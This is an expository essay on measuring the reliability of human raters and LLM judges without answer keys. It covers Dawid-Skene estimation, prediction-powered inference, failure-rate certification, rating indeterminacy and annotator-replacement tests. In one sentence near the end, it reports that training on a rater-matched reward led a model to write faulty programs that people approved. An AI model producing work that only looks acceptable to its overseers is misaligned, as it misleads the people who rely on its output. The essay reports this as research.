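Most human evaluations have nothing like a project's merge history. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate raters' error rates when nobody knows the true answers. Their problem came from medicine, where several doctors may record the same patient's history differently.

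It may seem impossible to measure accuracy without an answer key, but agreement between raters contains the necessary information if their errors are independent. Take three raters who choose between two labels, and suppose that each is equally accurate whichever label is correct. Write c for twice a rater's accuracy minus one, which is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. By the formula that converted GDPval's agreement rates to accuracies, twice the rate at which raters 1 and 2 agree, minus one, equals c₁c₂. Call this number r₁₂. The three pairs of raters give three such equations with three unknowns, and the solution for the first rater is

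c₁² = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃.

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of r are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so c₁² is 0.64, c₁ is 0.8 and rater 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3.

There is a second solution, in which the raters are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, because raters who are usually wrong on a two-way choice also agree with each other. To use the method, we therefore have to assume that most raters are better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that if too many raters reliably give the wrong answer, the model can't be used to identify the true labels.

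Dawid and Skene's method handles any number of raters and labels, and it gives each rater a separate error rate for each true label. A strict rater might reject many good answers but accept few bad ones. The calculation goes round in a loop:

1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and count how often each rater gave each label to items of each kind. Also count how common each kind of item is.
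3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each item has each true label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene call this procedure "slow but sure". In step 3, the probability that an item belongs to a category is proportional to the share of items in that category, multiplied by each rater's probability of giving their chosen label to an item in that category.

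Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example in which this overturns the majority. Category 1 contains 20% of items and category 2 contains 80%. Three raters label an item:

| Rater | Says "1" when the truth is 1 | Says "1" when the truth is 2 | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | 1 |
| Second | 65% | 30% | 1 |
| Third | 90% | 20% | 2 |

For category 1, the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975. For category 2, it is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. The item therefore has an 89% chance of belonging to category 2, although two of the three raters chose category 1. The first two raters choose category 1 so often that their votes are weak evidence, while the third rarely chooses category 2 for an item in category 1.

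The method also works well when some raters don't read the items. If someone answers "1" 90% of the time whatever the truth, each of their answers adds the same probability to both products, so it cancels out. A rater with a consistent personal bias can still be informative, because the model gives less weight to the label they overuse.

To test the approach, Passonneau and Carpenter asked crowd workers to choose the dictionary sense of a word in each of many sentences, and collected up to 25 labels per sentence. Trained annotators had agreed poorly on some of these words. The model still assigned a sense with high confidence in most sentences, and the crowd labels cost less than half as much as the conventional ones. That confidence is justified only if the word has one correct sense in each sentence and the raters' errors are independent.

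### What shared errors do to the estimates

The product in step 3 is correct only if raters' errors are independent once the true label is known. Passonneau and Carpenter saw this assumption fail in an earlier project on finding names in text, where annotators tended to miss the same hard names. When most raters share a bias, the method can give more weight to the less accurate raters.

Suppose two lay raters and a pharmacist compare medical answers. On four-fifths of the questions, each is right 90% of the time. On the remaining fifth, the worse answer leaves out a danger most people don't know about. The lay raters are each right on only 30% of these, but the pharmacist is still right on 90%.

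Over all the questions, the lay raters are right 78% of the time and the pharmacist 90%. But the lay raters agree with each other on 77.2% of questions and with the pharmacist on only 72.4%. The formula for c then gives these estimates:

| Rater | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each lay rater | 78% | 87% |
| Pharmacist | 90% | 80% |

The method would give the pharmacist's vote less weight than a lay rater's. Collecting votes on more questions wouldn't help, because the estimates already reproduce the three agreement rates exactly, so the votes give no sign of a problem. With four or more raters, the votes can sometimes show that errors aren't independent, but not which raters are right. To find that out, someone would have to look up the answers to some of the questions on which the pharmacist disagreed with the others.

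The assumption that raters err independently is especially doubtful for panels of LLM judges, which may come from the same model family or be trained on the same data. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with three judges, two of which share training data and prompt templates. Even with the correct error rate for every judge, a method that assumes independence chooses the wrong label, because it counts one mistake shared by the two similar judges as two pieces of evidence. The paper's alternative also estimates how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together.

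*JABER* (2026) is a method for checking existing labels. When judges agree, it estimates the probability that the label is correct and the probability that the judges share a bias, and updates both as new judgments come in. This is sensible, but extra judgments can distinguish between the two explanations only if some come from a source without the bias.

### Stable scores and correct scores

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) adapts Dawid and Skene's model to rank AI systems. It estimates each rater's error rates with the same iterative procedure, then gives each response an expected score instead of choosing a single label. A response with a 60% chance of being correct, a 30% chance of being partly correct and a 10% chance of being wrong earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75 points. A system's score is the average over its responses.

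The aim is a ranking that changes little when the raters change. Bonagiri and colleagues tested this on human judgments from MT-Bench by repeatedly leaving out some raters and measuring how far each system moved in the ranking. The standard deviation of a system's rank averaged 0.26 places with majority voting, 0.22 with Dawid and Skene's method and 0.20 with STABLEVAL. With every rater included, all three methods ranked the six systems in the same order. STABLEVAL gave every system a higher score than majority voting did, with the largest increases for the fourth- and fifth-ranked systems, Vicuna (from 0.48 to 0.62) and Alpaca (from 0.15 to 0.29).

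The MT-Bench test is imperfect because its raters chose between two responses, while STABLEVAL needs a label for each response. Bonagiri and colleagues counted a win as "correct", a tie as "partial" and a loss as "incorrect". A middling response that beats a weak opponent and loses to a strong one then gets one "correct" and one "incorrect" label, even though the two raters didn't disagree. With six systems and about seven labels per response, many of a response's labels must come from different match-ups. The model therefore probably treats some differences between opponents as rater error.

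In simulations, where the right answers are known, Dawid and Skene's method had the smallest error in every setting. STABLEVAL usually had a smaller error than majority voting when many raters were unreliable. When 40% of raters were adversarial, the average squared error was 0.0084 for majority voting, 0.0055 for STABLEVAL and 0.0035 for Dawid and Skene. But with only three labels per item, which is common in preference datasets, STABLEVAL did worse than majority voting (0.0057 against 0.0048), although the paper says STABLEVAL "consistently" improves on majority voting.

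A stable ranking is useful but not necessarily accurate. Ranking systems alphabetically, for example, would be perfectly stable. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes independent errors and that biases in the labels can carry over into the scores. If most raters favour long answers, leaving out a few raters at random will hardly change the ranking, and the favoured system will stay on top.

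### Combining a few human labels with many proxy labels

The methods so far try to get from human labels to the truth. A more popular family of methods accepts the human labels as they are and corrects the proxy to match them. In *prediction-powered inference*, a developer runs a cheap proxy on a large set of items, has people label a small random sample, and uses the sample to measure how far off the proxy is on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this estimate of an average:

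estimate = (proxy's average on the unlabelled items) + (average of human label − proxy label on the labelled items).

Suppose an LLM judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers. On another 500 randomly chosen answers, the judge passes 71% and people pass 62%. The judge's pass rate is 9 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 70 − 9 = 61%.

This needs no model of why the judge makes mistakes, and no assumption that its mistakes are random. The judge could always favour long answers, and the sample would still show by how much this raises the pass rate. The judge's quality affects only the precision of the estimate. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the 95% margin of error as

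1.96 × √(variance of (proxy − human) / n + variance of proxy / N),

where n is the number of labelled items and N the number of unlabelled ones. If the proxy nearly always matches the human label, the first term is small and the margin is narrow.

A mediocre judge can make things worse. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the proxy's contribution by a weight, which the method chooses from the data. A weight of 1 gives the original estimate and a weight of 0 ignores the proxy. For the example above, the margins in percentage points would be:

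| Judge's agreement with people | Human labels alone | Original method | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | ±4.3 | ±3.4 | ±3.2 |
| 74% | ±4.3 | ±4.5 | ±3.9 |

If a judge agrees with people on 74% of answers, which is good by the standards of most preference datasets, the original estimate is slightly less precise than one based on the 500 human labels alone. With the best weight, the judge's 10,000 verdicts improve precision, but only as much as about 100 extra human labels would. At 85% agreement, they improve it as much as nearly 400 would.

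Chen and colleagues compare this approach with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which here uses the same human labels to estimate the judge's error rates. They prove that the original version of prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the formula in large samples, and that for yes-or-no labels no method can do better than the version with the best weight. But the comparison assumes that people labelled a random sample of the same items. METR's human-written patches weren't a random sample of the AI-written ones, so METR could use only a correction that applies error rates from one set to the other.

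*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the proxy's predictions must be independent of the labelled data. If developers revise a judge's prompt until it matches their 500 labels, then use the same 500 to measure its bias, they will probably find less bias than there is in the 10,000 unlabelled items. They need to set some labels aside to measure the bias.

### The raters' own errors remain

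Let T be the true pass rate. Suppose the raters' average differs from it by b and the proxy's by d. The expected value of the estimate is then

(T + d) + [(T + b) − (T + d)] = T + b.

The proxy's bias d cancels, but the raters' bias b remains. If raters overlook errors in confident answers, they might pass 62% of answers when only 55% are right. Collecting more human labels then narrows the interval around 62% until it eventually excludes the true rate of 55%.

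Papers differ in how clearly they state that their corrected estimates are relative to human labels. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls its estimate "provably unbiased", which is true only relative to those labels. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) more clearly defines its target as the population mean of human labels. That is the right target for learning what people prefer, but not for learning which answers are correct.

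Even random errors bias a pass rate unless half of the answers are right, because otherwise they don't cancel out. If 80% of answers are right and raters independently misjudge 16% of both the right and the wrong answers, they will pass 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 70.4%, and prediction-powered inference would estimate the same figure. A developer who knows the raters' error rates, perhaps from items with known answers, can apply the earlier formula to recover (70.4 − 16) / (84 − 16) = 80%.

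### Certifying a failure rate

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, apply these ideas to a safety decision, in which a developer wants to show that a model fails on less than some share α of requests. A small set of human labels gives two error rates for an LLM judge: how often it flags a real failure (the true positive rate, TPR) and how often it flags an acceptable answer (the false positive rate, FPR). A model that fails at exactly the limit would have a share of its answers flagged equal to

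FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

If the failure limit is 25% and a judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of acceptable answers, the judge would flag 30% of the answers from a model exactly at the limit. A flag rate of 29% isn't enough to certify a model, because the judge's error rates are estimates. Feng and colleagues therefore lower the threshold by a margin that covers the uncertainty in both the data used to estimate the error rates and the data used to measure the flag rate.

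Suppose people label 100 answers and find 25 failures, while the judge labels 10,000. To keep the risk of certifying a bad model near 5%, the threshold drops from 30% to about 25%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 19%. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold would be 29%, or a true failure rate of 24%. Feng and colleagues call this loss of power the "Oracle Gap". Almost all of it comes from having only 100 human labels, so another 10,000 labels from the judge would hardly help. A similar test on the 100 human labels alone would require an observed failure rate below about 18%, so the judge adds very little here.

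Feng and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of offensive comments and on *Safe RLHF* data. The method beat human labels alone when the judge was accurate, but versions of prediction-powered inference usually beat it. They argue that it is still useful because it reports the judge's two error rates, which help a developer choose between judges. They describe its control of false certificates as guaranteed for finite samples, but the theorem includes an error term that shrinks as the datasets grow. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and may be poor when the human sample has only a few failures.

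The method also treats the human labels as correct, and Feng and colleagues write that any biases in them carry over into the certificate. If annotators catch only 60% of real failures and raise no false alarms, a model certified to fail on fewer than 5% of requests could be failing on up to 8.3%.

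## Validating a proxy when several answers are acceptable

Formulas that correct for rater error usually assume that each item has one right label. But on many rating forms, people judge qualities such as toxicity or helpfulness, where a careful rater may find two labels reasonable and can choose only one. A proxy's label can then differ from a rater's because the proxy evaluates the item differently, or only because it selects a different label from the same reasonable set.

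### How a response set becomes one label

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe human labeling as three steps. The rater starts with a response set, which contains every label they would consistently consider reasonable if they did the task carefully. They may then make an error, such as overlooking one way to read the item. If more than one label still seems reasonable and the form allows only one, they choose by some rule or habit.

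For a single item, let θ be the shares of raters who hold each response set. Let E be a table of the probabilities that a slip turns one set into another, and F a table of the probabilities that a rater with a given set ticks each label. The shares of labels on the completed forms are then

O = F × E × θ.

Suppose a form asks raters whether the reply "Nice work, genius" is toxic. Among them, 30% accept only Yes, 30% accept only No, and 40% think either could be right, because the reply could be teasing between friends or an insult between strangers. No one marks an answer by mistake. The raters who accept both answers pick Yes 20% of the time, perhaps because they don't like to accuse anyone, so 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 38% of the responses are Yes.

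A developer can run an LLM judge on the same reply many times and count its answers too. The table compares the raters with two invented judges:

| | Human raters | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only Yes | 30% | 30% | 38% |
| Accept only No | 30% | 30% | 62% |
| Accept both | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Pick Yes when torn | 20% | 90% | never torn |
| Tick Yes on the form | 38% | 66% | 38% |
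| Majority label | No | Yes | No |
| Find Yes reasonable | 70% | 70% | 38% |

Judge 1 interprets the reply exactly as the raters do but looks inaccurate, because its majority label is the opposite of theirs. Judge 2 never treats the reply as ambiguous, yet its labels match the raters' perfectly.

When a form makes raters choose one answer, adding more raters does not reveal how many find each answer reasonable. If 38% tick Yes, the share who find Yes reasonable could be anything from 38% to 100%, depending on how many of those who ticked No also found Yes reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues show that infinitely many mixtures of response sets (the sets of answers that raters find reasonable) fit the same labels unless the form has an option for every response set that raters might hold.

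Raters' mistakes distort the labels further. If a quarter of the raters who would otherwise be torn between Yes and No miss the reading on which the reply is an insult, the share of Yes labels falls from 38% to 36%. Asking raters to tick every reasonable label wouldn't correct this, because the same mistake would lower the share who tick Yes from 70% to 60%.

The model assumes that all raters make accidental errors at the same rate and choose in the same way when undecided. It also treats a rater's consistent misunderstanding as part of their real view.

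### The toxicity experiment

In the first version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity, using human ratings from the Civil Comments dataset. They imagined a filter that suppresses a comment when the share of raters who would consider "toxic" a reasonable label reaches a chosen threshold. A good judge leads the filter to the same decisions as human ratings would.

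The dataset contains only forced choices, so nobody knows the raters' response sets. The researchers had to assume a value for β, the probability that someone who ticked No ("not toxic") would also have accepted Yes ("toxic"). In the example above, 62% of raters ticked No, and 32% of all raters ticked No but would also have accepted Yes, so β is 32/62, or 52%. For Judge 1 it is 4/34, or 12%. The share who find Yes reasonable is the share who ticked it plus β times the share who ticked No, which for the raters is 0.38 + 0.52 × 0.62 = 0.70.

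The usual method, which picks the judge with the highest agreement rate, chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet at every value of β, because β doesn't change the labels. Sonnet was also the best judge for the filter when β was zero, but Mistral Small was better when β was 0.3 or more. At 0.3, the filter's decisions matched people's 34.5% less often with Sonnet than with Mistral Small.

To see whether 0.3 was realistic, the researchers asked the models for both kinds of answer. Sonnet had a β of 0.32 and Mistral Small 0.44, while the other three were between 0.04 and 0.11. The researchers argue that people could plausibly be at 0.3 too, since the two models that agreed best with human labels were both above it. This is weak support, because they also argue that matching people's labels doesn't show that a judge handles cases with several acceptable answers as people do. The 34% is better read as a possible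 loss from using the usual method than as a typical one.

The result also depends on what the filter is for. A site that wants to remove whatever a good share of readers could reasonably call toxic needs to know those readers' response sets. If it wants to remove only what most people would call toxic when forced to choose, the ordinary labels are the right standard and β is irrelevant.

For a site of the first kind, small changes in β can matter a lot. A comment that 40% of raters call toxic reaches a 50% cutoff if a sixth of the other raters would also accept that label. In the Civil Comments data, raising β from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated share of toxic comments, so many comments must have been just below the cutoff.

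The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (NeurIPS 2025), extends the work to 11 rating tasks and nine models. The usual methods chose judges that performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. An intermediate version with eight models describes some of the tasks in more detail. When the models judged whether summaries were fluent, their β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53, so the difference between 12% and 52% in the invented example is plausible. Here, one common measure of agreement ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choosing the higher-ranked model added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

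These experiments also assumed the human response sets, using the range of β the researchers had found in the models. The experiments show convincingly that models differ in how they choose when several answers seem acceptable, but how people choose is still largely unmeasured.

### Changing the form or the measure

Guerdan and colleagues' simplest proposed remedy is to add a "Maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both Yes and No are reasonable. The form in the example would then record 30% Yes, 30% No and 40% Maybe, and a developer could easily tell the two judges apart. For comparisons between two responses, the equivalent is a tie option. It needs a careful definition, because some raters will take a tie to mean that the responses are equally good, and others will take it to mean that one suits beginners and the other experts.

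If the options can't change, raters can tick every label they find reasonable. The developer then compares the share of raters who accept each label with the share of the judge's runs that accept it. In the example, 70% of raters accept Yes and 70% accept No, and Judge 1's rates are the same. Judge 2's rates are 32 points too low on Yes and 8 points too low on No. This kind of form may take more thought to fill in and so make each rating more expensive, according to the paper.

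A developer who already has thousands of forced choices could collect both forced choices and response sets for a small sample, estimate how raters choose when torn (β), and apply that estimate to the rest. Judges chosen this way, using 100 such items, were almost as good as those chosen using complete response sets. But the raters were simulated, and within each task they had the same β on every item. Real raters who are torn may be more likely to call a sarcastic comment toxic than a political one, and then an average β would be wrong for both.

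When only forced-choice ratings are available, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the full distributions of votes instead of the majority labels. Suppose 51% of raters say Yes. A judge that always says Yes matches their majority label, while a judge that says Yes in 49% of its runs does not, even though it is far closer to the raters. Comparing the distributions corrects this. Judge 1 still does poorly, because its 66% is 28 points away from the raters' 38%.

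The best of these distributional measures did nearly as well as response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The paper's first version recommends Jensen–Shannon divergence, while the intermediate version recommends a form of Kullback–Leibler divergence. The choice of formula therefore seems less settled than the general advice to keep all the votes.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

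Even with a good measure of agreement, a developer has to decide what score is high enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose using the raters themselves as the pass mark. The test needs at least three raters and about 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Set one rater aside, and score how well their label on each item matches the other raters' labels.
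2. Score the judge's label against the same other raters.
3. Count the items on which the judge does at least as well as the rater, and those on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share of items is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

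Suppose the judge and the first rater give the same label on 75 of 100 items. They differ on another 9, but the other two raters are split, so neither does better. On the remaining 16, the other two raters both agree with the judge on 7 and with the first rater on 9. The judge therefore does at least as well as the rater on 91 items, and the rater does at least as well as the judge on 93. If the judge is allowed to trail by up to 10 percentage points, it wins this comparison (p is about 0.025) despite being slightly worse.

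Calderon and colleagues ran the test on six models and ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of the datasets. The test answers a practical question that an agreement rate alone does not, and a judge can pass without matching the majority label more often than people do.

Passing still depends on how good the raters are. In the invented dataset, the longer answer is better on 80% of items, and most raters wrongly prefer it on the rest. With three raters per item, a program that always picks the longer answer would do at least as well as a rater on 98.7% of items, while a proxy that is never wrong would do so on 95.7%. Both would probably pass with a 10-point allowance, but the program that always picks the longer answer would score higher.

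The original test requires the same raters to label the whole set, which crowdsourcing projects rarely arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and a few human labels for each, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by up to a tenth. If alpha is 0.40 with human labels only, disagreement is 0.60, so alpha may fall to 0.34. The judge passes if the increase stays within this limit in at least 95% of the draws.

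Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, 11 of which the earlier tests could not have used. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or in 95 when each model used whichever of five prompting methods suited it best. The second figure may somewhat overstate performance because every model had several attempts. Success depended mainly on the task, so a judge validated on one task may not work on another.

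The researchers recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is little common opinion for a judge to preserve. The general readers who judged literary writing had a kappa of 0.08, which would be well below this threshold.

A judge can also pass even if it never reflects a minority's view. If four-fifths of raters hold one view and a fifth hold the opposite, a judge that always gives the majority's answer will raise agreement and pass easily. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group whose views matter, though each item then needs at least three raters from that group.

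Neither test solves the problem of forced choices. Both would compare the labels that raters ticked, so Judge 1 would do badly on replies like "Nice work, genius".

### Three claims that "validated" can make

A developer who describes a judge as "validated against humans" may mean only that, on similar items and the same form, it gives roughly the labels that the raters in the pool would have given. Held-out agreement and the replacement tests can support this claim. The claim is enough if the developer would otherwise have paid the same raters for more labels and there was already good reason to trust them.

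A more ambitious claim is that the judge predicts what a stated population prefers, such as everyone who uses a product. The developer then has to show that the raters represent those people. Suppose 60% of younger people prefer answer A but only 30% of older people do. A would win with 54% of the vote in a pool that is 80% younger, but lose with 45% in a population split evenly between the two groups. Reweighting the votes by age would fix this if the older raters resembled other older people, but people who rate chatbot answers online may not be typical of their age group.

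The make-up of a pool can matter as much on real questions. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% favoured privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% favoured equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. A small change in the pool's make-up could reverse the majority label, so an accurate proxy for one Malaysian pool might be a poor proxy for another.

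The last claim is that the judge tracks a quality that raters can misjudge, such as whether a program works. Human labels alone can't establish this. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward matched the raters' judgments closely, but training on it still led the model to write faulty programs that people approved.

### Three views of disagreement

The claim a developer should try to support depends partly on what disagreement between raters means. One view is that raters disagree because some of them are wrong about a single right answer. This is clearly true of some questions. For example, a rater who disagrees with others because they have never heard that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys is mistaken. The view also fits evidence that people often contradict themselves when they judge the same pair of responses twice, and it lets a developer use statistical methods that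 estimate each rater's accuracy.

These methods assume that each item has a single correct answer. If 70% of raters always prefer the shorter response and 30% always prefer the longer one, Dawid and Skene's method will estimate that the 30% are almost always wrong, and adding items will make that estimate more certain.

Others see disagreement as information about the range of views the public holds. Chua and colleagues credit Aroyo and Welty (2015), among others, with showing that raters can disagree because a text is ambiguous or because they interpret it differently. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence date. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Either date is reasonable, depending on what the question means, but a model rewarded only for the most popular answer will learn to stop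 giving the other.

To find out how often several answers are acceptable, Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI responses to 107 prompts on locally contested subjects. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants marked each one as acceptable or not, with a short reason. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three participants.

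This is weak evidence of plural standards, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each of them had accepted a random 65%, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-accepted responses. The share of such prompts therefore doesn't show whether participants saw merit in several viewpoints or weren't very selective.

The paper also reports that picking one winner per prompt made the first response look dominant, with 57 wins against 36 and 14, although the second had slightly more acceptances in total. Ties may well explain the first response's lead. With three raters, two responses often get the same number of votes, and if raters accepted responses at random and the earlier response always won ties, the first would win about 56 times. The written reasons are better evidence than the counts, because some of them justify a losing response with a coherent local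 or practical consideration.

Chua and colleagues don't claim that every losing response is valid, and the pluralist view is weakest at deciding which ones are. Without a test of validity, a common mistake looks the same as a legitimate minority opinion. Their study uses a majority vote of three raters as its test, which can also hide minority opinions. If raters are assigned at random, a group that makes up a fifth of the pool would supply two of the three on only about 10% of prompts.

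Another way to handle disagreement is to decide in advance what the labels should mean. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) distinguish descriptive annotation, where raters are encouraged to give their own opinions, from prescriptive annotation, where they are asked to apply one standard written by the dataset's makers. They argue that a project should openly choose one, because otherwise it is hard to know what a disagreement means.

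Prescriptive annotation makes most sense when an organisation has to treat like cases alike, as when a site moderates comments. If two moderators disagree, either a rule is unclear or someone has misapplied it, and the organisation can correct either problem. An expert can rule on cases that the written rules don't cover. Guerdan and colleagues' instruction to tick "Maybe" when torn is a small prescriptive rule.

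The main objection is that agreement under a rule shows only that people followed the rule. A rule that treats every use of a slur as toxic could produce excellent agreement while suppressing people who quote abuse they have received. If one expert settles the hard cases, that expert's blind spots become part of the standard.

Different views can apply to different parts of a dataset, or even of a single answer. In the blood-pressure example, whether ibuprofen can harm the kidneys is a matter of fact, how warm the tone should be is a matter of taste, and whether an assistant should recommend a drug without knowing the patient's other medicines is a matter of policy. If raters are asked only which answer is better, each vote mixes all three. Separate questions would let the developer check the facts against medical references, poll users about tone and write a rule for the policy question.

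### What checks the experts?

If experts settle the crowd's disagreements, a developer still needs to know how often the experts are right. Checking them against a second panel of experts raises the same question about that panel, and two panels with the same training may make the same mistakes.

When several answers are acceptable, researchers can test experts with planted errors. A researcher who changes a safe dose in a good answer to a dangerous one knows which version is worse without asking anyone. If experts catch 45 of 50 planted errors, their estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval from 79% to 96%. They should also see unaltered answers, because an expert who objected to everything would catch all 50 errors. METR's previously merged patches were examples of work that reviewers ought to accept.

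The catch rate measures only how well experts find the kinds of error that researchers planted. A wrong number may be much easier to spot than a missing warning, and experts who know that some answers contain planted errors may read more carefully than usual. Planting also works poorly for matters of taste, because a researcher who deliberately makes an answer "less helpful" has to rely on their own idea of what helpful means.

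Later outcomes can expose mistakes that nobody anticipated. A patch that looked sound may break something six months after it is merged, and a forecast eventually comes true or doesn't. But outcomes take time, and they are usually available only for choices that somebody acted on. If experts approve 60 of 100 patches and 54 of those work well, 90% of the approvals were right, but nobody learns how many of the 40 rejected patches would also have worked. A team could run a random sample of the rejected patches in a test environment, but it could not ethically try out medical advice that its experts considered dangerous.

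Someone also has to choose which outcome to use. It is easy to measure whether users come back the next day, but they may come back for flattery as well as for good answers.

Discussion is quicker, but it can be hard to tell whether people learned from each other or just gave way, as with the 95% agreement among Stiennon and colleagues' researchers. Suppose three experts are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another. If they always adopt the view that most of them started with, the group will be right 78% of the time. If anyone who is right can always persuade the others, it will be right 97% of the time. The experts finish in complete agreement in both cases, so we can't tell from the final agreement rate which kind of discussion took place.

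Planted errors could help to show whether discussion spreads knowledge among the experts or produces conformity. Each expert would record a private verdict before the discussion and another after it, and the researcher would look at the items on which one expert was right at first and two were wrong. If the two who were wrong usually change their minds, the discussion is spreading knowledge. If the expert who was right usually gives in, it is producing conformity, and the team would do better to keep the verdicts from before the discussion.

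This check requires known answers, so it can't settle questions of taste or policy. Users are the best authority on what they like, although a developer can ask them again a few days later, or after giving them facts they lacked, to see whether their answers change. Experts can check whether raters applied a policy correctly, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to choose the policy. The organisation that writes it has to defend that choice to the people it affects, and can't do so by citing a high agreement rate.
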